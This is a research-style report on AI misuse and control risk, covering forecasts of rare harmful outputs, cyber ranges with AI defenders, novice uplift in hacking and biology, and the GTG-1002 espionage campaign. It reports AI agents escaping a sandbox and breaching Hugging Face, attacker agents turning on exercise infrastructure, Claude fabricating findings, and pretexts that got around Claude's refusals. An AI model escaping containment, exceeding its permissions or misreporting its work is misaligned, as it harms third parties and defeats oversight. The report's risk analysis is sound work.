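For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in *n* should then score above −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, as the method assumes, it will be 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The riskiest query in a group of 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

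To study misuse, Jones and colleagues tested older Claude models with queries designed to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used results from 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

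They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether models would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

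Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their forecasts went no further than a thousand times the size of the test, because checking larger ones would have taken too much computation. Most of their misuse tests measured the chance of a particular sentence or keyword, as an easier substitute for judging whether the instructions were useful. The forecast depends on just ten scores, so an unrepresentative test can make it inaccurate. It also assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries, which is doubtful if attackers adapt. None of the experiments involved an agent carrying out a long task, where measuring the chance of a rare action would require many long runs.

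*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) measured the chance that a model's response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested. A forecast can be too low when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test, because a line through the common prompts gives no information about the missing kind. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred.

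Better statistics can't recover what the test left out, so Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, while blocking changes that would make individual responses riskier. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for safety did.

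Another approach is to measure the rare probabilities with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one response per request. They gave several small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

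Angell and colleagues avoided taking 10,000 samples by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is a thousand times likelier than the original to give a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another.

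## When does failure still protect the target?

Retries help an attacker only if the same way in still works after a failed attempt. They are therefore much less useful to a state-backed group trying to get into one guarded system than to a criminal with many possible targets. Irregular adds that failure could have legal or political consequences for such a group, which may need a very high chance of success within a few tries.

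How much a low success rate protects a single target depends on how often failures give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out permanently. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of getting in is:

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

An agent with a 2% success rate will eventually get in if nobody notices its failures. If defenders notice one failure in a hundred, its chance of getting in is 67%. If they notice one in ten, it is 17%, and if they notice every failure, it is 2%.

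Detection does much less to stop an attacker with many possible targets. At a 2% success rate, one attempt at each of 1,000 companies would produce about 20 break-ins, even if every other company noticed the attempt. There would be fewer if the first companies to notice warned the rest.

### Five conditions

A low success rate can limit harm in any of these cases:

- The attacker has only one chance. A thief might steal a login code that works once. If the agent enters it on the wrong page, the code is useless, even if nobody notices.
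- Failure alerts someone who can respond. A spy agency that wants one ministry's emails may lose its way in after a single clumsy attempt, because the ministry changes its passwords and starts looking for intruders.
- The agent can't check a step. In the AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff describe asking a coding agent to look for flaws in their research platform by reading its source code. This produced more "high" and "critical" warnings than any other method they tried, but an experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious than the agent suggested or impossible to exploit. A criminal with stolen code and no access to the running system would have the same trouble picking out the real flaws.
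- The work is physical. Irregular notes that a failed cyberattack, unlike a physical one, can leave the target unchanged. Someone who has to plug a device into a computer in a guarded building may be arrested on the first try.
- The attacker needs access for a long time. A spy who wants to read messages for six months has to go unnoticed every day. With a 99% chance of doing so each day, the chance of lasting 180 days is only about 16%. A thief who copies a customer list in one night runs much less risk.

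The first two conditions protect the target less if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software, because the defender doesn't see the failures that happen there.

### What cyber ranges leave out

Much of the evidence that agents can take over whole networks comes from cyber ranges, which remove most of these obstacles. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. An agent that sets off many alerts therefore gets the same score as one that sets off none.

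Scores from these ranges therefore overstate how well an agent would do against a network with good defences. They may also understate how careful agents can be, since an agent has no reason to be careful when its mistakes have no consequences.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds some of the missing obstacles. Its eight simulated networks contain 156 computers, 113 of which are decoys outside the route an attacker has to find. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake systems meant to lure and expose intruders. In a few, an AI defender watches for suspicious activity and responds. Some computers also restart periodically, to test whether an agent can keep its access.

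GPT-5.5 did best of the six AI systems tested, completing 31.7% of the network tasks on an average attempt and 43.9% at least once in three attempts. The others averaged between 6% and 15%. Agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, but they could quickly regain access after antivirus software removed their files.

It is hard to tell how much the defences contributed to these low scores, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the same networks without defences. They also attributed many failures to the agents' ordinary weaknesses. Agents wasted effort on computers with no exploitable flaw, and after breaking into a company's internal wiki, they failed to search it properly for passwords.

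### The same attack with and without a defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues made that comparison in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). Their attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and in the main tests another copy of the model defended the network. The defender had administrator access to the computers it protected. In two exercises from a company that trains armies and governments, the defender also had a map of the network and a 30-minute head start.

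| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| Small test network, one hour | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| Larger test network, one hour | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company exercise | 11 computers in 4 h 11 min | 6 computers in 12 h 9 min |
| Military exercise | 16 computers in about 48 h | 0 computers in 6 h 53 min |

Each captured flag marks a successful break-in. The zeros in the first two rows come from tests where defenders covered every computer. A defender on only one computer made little difference. The attacker still captured four of the six flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the larger one.

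On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers, so a company that did this would shut out its customers as well as its attackers. In both complete defences, the defenders had locked down the computers before the attacker could establish itself. These results are therefore evidence for prevention, but they are little help in judging whether failed attempts give an attacker away.

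In the company exercise, the defender counted 6,192 password guesses and blocked the attacker's address, but it still lost because it had left the default passwords on its own monitoring system. The attacker took about three times as long as it did without a defender, but it gained control of the system that manages the company's accounts. It also compromised six computers instead of 11. That is weaker evidence that the defender helped, because the attacker also compromised only six in another run with no defender, in which some workstations crashed.

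The military exercise is the best example of failures giving an attacker away. The monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes, and the defender shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in and failed. But the 48 hours in the table are the total for several sessions, and in one undefended session of about four hours the attacker took only three computers. Part of the difference between the defended and undefended results may therefore come from the shorter time the attacker had in the defended session.

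The researchers then repeated both exercises with a smaller model as the defender. In the company exercise, the smaller model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The attacker still took over 11 computers in 4 hours 45 minutes, much as it had with no defender. In the military exercise, the smaller model put its blocking rules in the wrong place, but the attacker took over no computers because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

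There was only one run for each pairing of exercise and defending model, so luck could explain some of these differences.

During development, attackers that couldn't make progress began to attack the defender's own machine and the systems running the exercise, until the researchers told them not to. A defence that protects one target may therefore push an agent towards unintended ones.

### Do defenders notice?

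A failed attempt can't alert anyone if the monitoring misses it. The AI Security Institute ran agents on a test copy of its platform that had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials. One model found a five-step way to reach other users' data for less than £150.

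The agents in that exercise started with an ordinary researcher's access, and an intruder with a valid account may be harder to notice than one from outside. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that agents' mistakes give them away, especially since the institute tests hacking agents professionally and many companies probably have weaker monitoring.

Evidence from real attacks is more encouraging for defenders. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers current AI-driven attacks noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC warns that this may change if developers of attack tools prioritise stealth. It can also judge only the attacks it knows about, and it is less likely to know about quiet ones.

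Models don't seem to be getting stealthier as fast as they are getting better at breaking in. For example, GPT-6 Astra's large gains in Irregular's tests did not extend to evasion. But an easily detected attack can still succeed. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents involving tools that are easy to detect, and one such tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October 2026.

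### Failed attempts as cover

Failed attacks also burden the defender. Irregular points out that defenders have to find the real threats among failed attacks and harmless traffic, and that thorough monitoring can cost more than attacking. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts on a network, each setting off one alert, and one succeeds. If ordinary staff meanwhile set off another 950 alerts, only one alert in a thousand marks the break-in.

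A person who spent five minutes on each of the 4,157 alerts in the military exercise would need almost 350 hours. The AI defender coped by blocking the source of the alerts instead of investigating each one. Blocking is harder when the alerts come from many attackers at once. On a quiet network, a burst of alerts is a warning, but a company that agents probe every day may come to treat such bursts as routine.

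Defenders could have AI sort the alerts and respond to them. But in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon thinks autonomous defences are still too immature to rely on.

Low reliability can hold back defenders more than attackers, and the mistakes in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues help to explain why. One set of defenders cut off every server on a network. In the company exercise, the smaller model locked itself out of its own machine after four hours and could do nothing more. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake like that loses one run, which may have cost a few dollars, but a hospital whose defensive agent does the same could lose access to its patient records.

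### Does success in a test predict harm?

Even a range with realistic defenders would leave out the criminals' choices. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that solving a test is therefore weak evidence of harm. A standard risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it will be. A capability test identifies something that could go wrong, but only partly shows how often it will happen. That also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, and they are more likely to if it saves money, lets them attack more people, requires little skill and gets past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it and whether it lets them do anything new.

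One precedent is phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sharp drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing the emails was probably never the hard part. Fluent writing may even be the wrong thing to test. The security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their messages obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

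The second precedent is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an AI system misreads them. Thousands of papers discuss them, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the mathematical methods from this research to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simple, such as wearing a mask.

Using their framework, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from chat assistants that answer attackers' technical questions as moderate. The models usually agreed to help and were moderately accurate, but their help gave attackers little advantage and had limited potential for harm.

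The precedents are limited as evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges, because criminals may take time to adopt a new tool. A year or two without a visible rise in attacks doesn't show whether they are adopting it slowly or not at all.

Later events have supported slow adoption. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a campaign against roughly 30 organisations by a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. It was the first publicly documented state-backed campaign in which an AI model carried out most of the intrusion work. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

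A general rise in attacks took longer to appear. By late September 2026, software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months, but attacks had not risen comparably. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that at the start of November experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Both statements could be true if AI had mostly replaced human effort in attacks that would have happened anyway, or if reports of the new attacks took weeks to arrive.

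The claim that attackers hadn't adopted AI on a large scale is now out of date, but the paper's account of what drives adoption has held up. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to ready-made attack software combined with cheap, capable open models, and finds that AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and easier to run at scale. Those are close to the conditions Lukošiūtė and Swanda listed.

Their doubts about tests have also partly held up. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that these attackers exploit are new, and good basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. A model's score at finding zero-days would have predicted this first wave of attacks poorly, because they depended more on cheap, persistent searching for mistakes that organisations had not fixed.

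## Can people make up for what an agent does badly?

A person who directs an agent can take over the parts of a job that it does badly. Dominic Coey sets out a toy model of this in *On Jaggedness* (2026). A job consists of *n* tasks, and its output is the product of the skill applied to each one, so a single very weak task can spoil everything. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If people can hand over each task separately at little cost, every task goes to whoever is better at it:

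output = max(*h*₁, *a*₁) × max(*h*₂, *a*₂) × … × max(*h*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

Here *h* is the person's skill at a task and *a* is the AI's. For an attack, these can stand for chances of success. Take an invented attack with three tasks:

| Task | Agent | Person | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Write an exploit | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Use it without being noticed | 10% | 90% | 90% |
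| Whole attack | 8% | 5% | 73% |

The team succeeds nine times as often as the agent would alone. The agent's clumsiness no longer matters, and the team would still succeed 73% of the time if the agent had no chance of staying hidden.

That division works if the agent can write the exploit on a private copy of the software and the person can then use it on the real network. Suppose instead that the exploit needs constant adjustment on the live network, so whoever writes it must also stay hidden. The agent would manage both tasks 9% of the time and the person 18%, so the team does best if the person does both, but its chance of success falls to 16%. If either the agent or the person must do all three tasks, the team does best to use the agent, which would succeed 8% of the time. Doubling the agent's weakest skill would then double its chance of success.

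A helper who shares the agent's weakness is no use either. If the person also had a 10% chance of completing the third task, the team would succeed no more often than the agent alone.

Coey expects companies to reorganise messy jobs into separate tasks, because they can then profit from AI long before it is good at everything. Criminals have the same incentive. Coey adds that dividing the work between people and AI takes little effort if the AI can tell when a person would do a task better and hand it over. Current agents often can't, since many report failed work as finished. Somebody then has to check the results, and the simple formula leaves out the time this takes.

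### An espionage campaign

Hackers have already divided up an attack in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. In September 2025, the company detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

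Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords on other systems, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

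Ordinary software made up for agents' tendency to lose track of long projects. The group built a program that split each attack into small jobs, assigned them to separate copies of Claude, and recorded the attack's progress. Claude also wrote detailed notes, so work could resume days later without a person having to reconstruct what had been done.

The small jobs also hid the purpose of the attack. Each one looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Coey warns that it is dangerous for an AI to be good at explaining dangerous things but bad at judging people's intentions. The attackers relied on that weakness, because Claude would have been more likely to refuse if it had recognised what they intended.

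Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The group's operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller for a team that includes people, because trying a password takes seconds and an experienced spy can probably recognise a worthless document quickly.

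Outside researchers doubted that Claude had done so much. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why attackers could get what they wanted from the models 90% of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Ars Technica pointed out that the group used existing tools that defenders can easily detect, and asked how useful the automation was if so few of the attacks succeeded.

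The doubts about the percentage are reasonable, because it is Anthropic's own estimate, based partly on how fast the requests arrived, and the company didn't publish the techniques in enough detail for others to check. Even an accurate figure would be little help in working out who was indispensable. In Coey's model, a five-minute task can decide the whole job, so the 10 to 20% of the work done by people may have included the parts that Claude could not do. Newer models have since succeeded on whole simulated networks, which makes a high degree of automation more believable but doesn't establish what Claude did in 2025.

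The low success rate is a weaker objection. Nobody knows how many of the same 30 organisations the group would have broken into by hand. If people had to supply only 10 to 20% of the effort, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. They would then break into more organisations than they could by hand, even if the success rate on each target fell by half. The expected cost per success should still include the operators' hours, which would be harder for a group with few skilled people to supply than for a state.

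### Novices and hacking

GTG-1002's operators were professionals. The research organisation RAND tested what AI does for people with much less skill in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave three simulated attacks to 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI.

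The chatbots made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and five points higher for technical participants. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. The novices' largest gains came on the first questions of each attack, so the chatbots seem to have helped them start more than finish. The models' safeguards also blocked at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to try at least three more times.

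RAND then repeated the challenges with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and this time the AI carried out the attacks itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The original participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

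One explanation is that a novice with a chatbot still has to carry out every step. The chance of completing a step is then the chance that the advice is right multiplied by the chance that the novice follows it correctly, whereas Coey's formula uses the better of two skills. If the advice is right 90% of the time and the novice follows it correctly 60% of the time, each step succeeds 54% of the time and a five-step attack succeeds about 5% of the time. An agent that follows its own advice without mistakes would complete the same attack 59% of the time.

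The two RAND studies can't show how much of the improvement came from this change, because the models were also newer. The second study had other limits:

- No novices took part. The researchers gave the kind of instructions a novice might give, but they already knew that the challenges had solutions and what a solution looked like.
- As in the AI Security Institute's ranges, nobody was defending the targets.
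- One model took advantage of progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money.

Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests without defenders leave out the help that AI gives defenders. But they think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to break into many unpatched systems, if they can't already. This assumption goes beyond what the experiment showed, but it fits the NCSC's findings about cheap AI attacks on old weaknesses.

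The study gives good evidence that novices now have less to do. In 2025, a novice with a chatbot had to understand commands, type them and interpret the errors. By April 2026, they only had to install a program, describe a goal and restart the agent when it froze. Many people without technical training can do that, and a chatbot can help with the installation.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

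In biology, an agent can know what to do and still be unable to do it, because much of the work is done by hand. Tests mostly measure the knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on the AI Security Institute's questions about fixing failed experiments. Scores have kept rising since. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that the model beat every model the group had tested before on three of four knowledge tests.

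Models also help novices with work on paper or on a screen. In an AI Security Institute study, the odds of writing a feasible experimental plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used a model as for people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. Agents can do some of this work without help. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts at tasks that combine biology and software, such as writing code for a laboratory robot.

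None of these results show how much an inexperienced person could do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, without teachers, on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with no software to screen out dangerous questions.

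Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant.

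The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show that there was none. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

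Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access came to think the models would have helped them more. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. A video can show how a technique should look, which is hard to convey in text.

### Were their hands the problem?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers an explanation for the novices' results other than a lack of manual skill. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task in which people had to choose materials and a method, which requires only a computer, before starting the work by hand.

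The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that about four in five had failed at the work by hand. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used those, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded in their final attempt, so the success rate for the work by hand may have been as high as 41%, about twice what it had seemed.

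The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for the whole group. Still, the models' mistakes were clearly part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. Newer models might therefore help novices considerably more, even if the novices' manual skills are no better.

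Some biosecurity researchers think people overestimate how hard the manual work is. Experts often describe "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, as a barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) separates basic laboratory skills from expert judgment. Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate that a novice can learn the manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They note that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in a competition to engineer biological systems. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is poor protection.

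The 2025 trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot, which the trial's designers had not expected. But students in competitions usually have teachers and equipment, and very few of the trial's participants completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks. The trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because participants had a working laboratory and the materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

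There is little evidence from later work. The AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In the 2025 trial, heavier use didn't predict success. The institute has published few details, and people who use a model more may simply be more determined. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote only that future trials could find a stronger effect with newer models.

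For now, developers have to make a judgment without that evidence. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, though not with certainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Jia and colleagues draw a similar distinction between basic skills and expert judgment.

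Even if AI greatly improved novices' success in the laboratory, the risk of an outbreak would not rise in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely given that result, which is still a serious increase. The smaller rise in risk makes sense if many outbreaks would come from accidents or trained scientists, or if a would-be attacker faces obstacles outside the laboratory.

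### Who has the missing skill?

Trained scientists may gain more from AI than novices do, because they already have some of the abilities it lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that even basic university training in biology may help people ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The 2025 trial found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit of AI, but it covered only growing cells, and none of its participants had much experience. It therefore provides little evidence about graduate students, who would be more plausible attackers than most of the participants.

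An agent may need very little help from someone who knows the subject. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested scientific judgment by giving agents the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics and asking them to decide what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but usually chose the wrong next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it.

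An expert could supply that sentence in a few seconds, but a novice couldn't and might not realise that the agent needed it. Adding a person therefore helps most when the person knows enough to notice the agent's mistakes. In Coey's formula each task goes to whoever does it better, but a team can't make that choice if nobody on it can recognise a wrong answer.

Slow feedback makes this worse. GTG-1002's operators could find out almost at once that a password was false. A novice in a laboratory may follow a wrong suggestion for days before an experiment fails, and even then may not be able to tell whether the advice or the execution was to blame. In eight weeks, an attacker can check many thousands of passwords but run only a limited number of experiments.

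### Can machines do the work by hand?

If nobody on the team has the manual skill, a robot might supply it, but general-purpose laboratory robots are still limited. In *WetRobo* (2026), a coding agent controlled a robot by writing and improving its own programs. The robot lifted the lid of a dish, removed a bottle cap and opened the door of an incubator, all of which a person could learn to do in a minute. It did show useful progress in adapting to new surroundings, because it removed the bottle cap in two separate laboratories, whereas a rival system trained on examples from the first laboratory failed in the second.

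Purpose-built laboratories can require much less practical skill from users than bench work does. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents take ordinary written requests, plan the experiments and run the equipment. But people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replaced its supplies, helped when equipment failed, and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and they did not test whether novices could do anything dangerous.

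AutoDNA is an example of the reorganisation that Coey expects. Its builders separated the manual work from the request, so the laboratory's staff still need manual skill but the person making the request no longer does. An outsider without that skill would need access to such a laboratory, and its owners could check what people ask it to make.

For now, an agent's weaknesses are much more likely to stop an attack in biology than in hacking. A hacking team can split most of the work into tasks that run on a computer, and the work left for people is either quick for a professional or, in RAND's challenges, simple enough for almost anyone. In a laboratory, somebody has to do the work by hand, notice when it is going wrong and wait to find out whether it worked. A trained biologist may be able to do this for an agent, but a novice often can't, and better advice will help only with failures caused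 by bad advice.

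## Does withholding access from an unreliable agent work?

Withholding access works only if the agent needs somebody's permission to reach what it could damage, and an agent that is good at breaking into computers may not need it.

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a share *g* of its systems, and the agent can break into a share *b* of the rest. The share it can reach is:

reach = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

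An agent that has permission to use 5% of the systems and can't break into the others can reach only that 5%. If it can break into 40% of the systems it lacks permission to use, it can reach 43%, and taking away all its permissions would lower that only to 40%. Withholding access therefore works well against an agent that can't hack, however unreliable it is, but badly against one that can.

Several incidents in 2026 tested the assumption on systems that belonged to real organisations.

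### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which asks an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy. The other was an unreleased research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from the internet, OpenAI's other systems and other agents. The agents could still install software from an internal package server, which fetched it from outside.

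That server became the way out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the package server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the test can continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI discovers the takeover and blocks the flaws behind it |
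| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet through a different flaw in the server |
| 10 July | An agent finds working passwords for Hugging Face accounts that users had left exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the attack |

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets on its live service. They took full control of at least one machine, obtained internal passwords and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached the live service.

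METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents contacted one another on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used the research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

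Agents usually struggle with long attacks because they lose track of the work, and the message board helped with this. For example, the agent that started the board later passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

These findings rest on six days of work and about 1,300 very long records. The researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and they caught it making mistakes. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The dates and the list of systems the agents reached come mainly from OpenAI's report, which the researchers didn't check.

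### Who noticed?

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and announced the breach on 16 July. According to Scientific American, the company said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the attack. It had recognised the attacker as an autonomous agent system but didn't know which model was behind it.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' role in the breach while investigating an alert about a separate attack the agents had made on OpenAI's systems.

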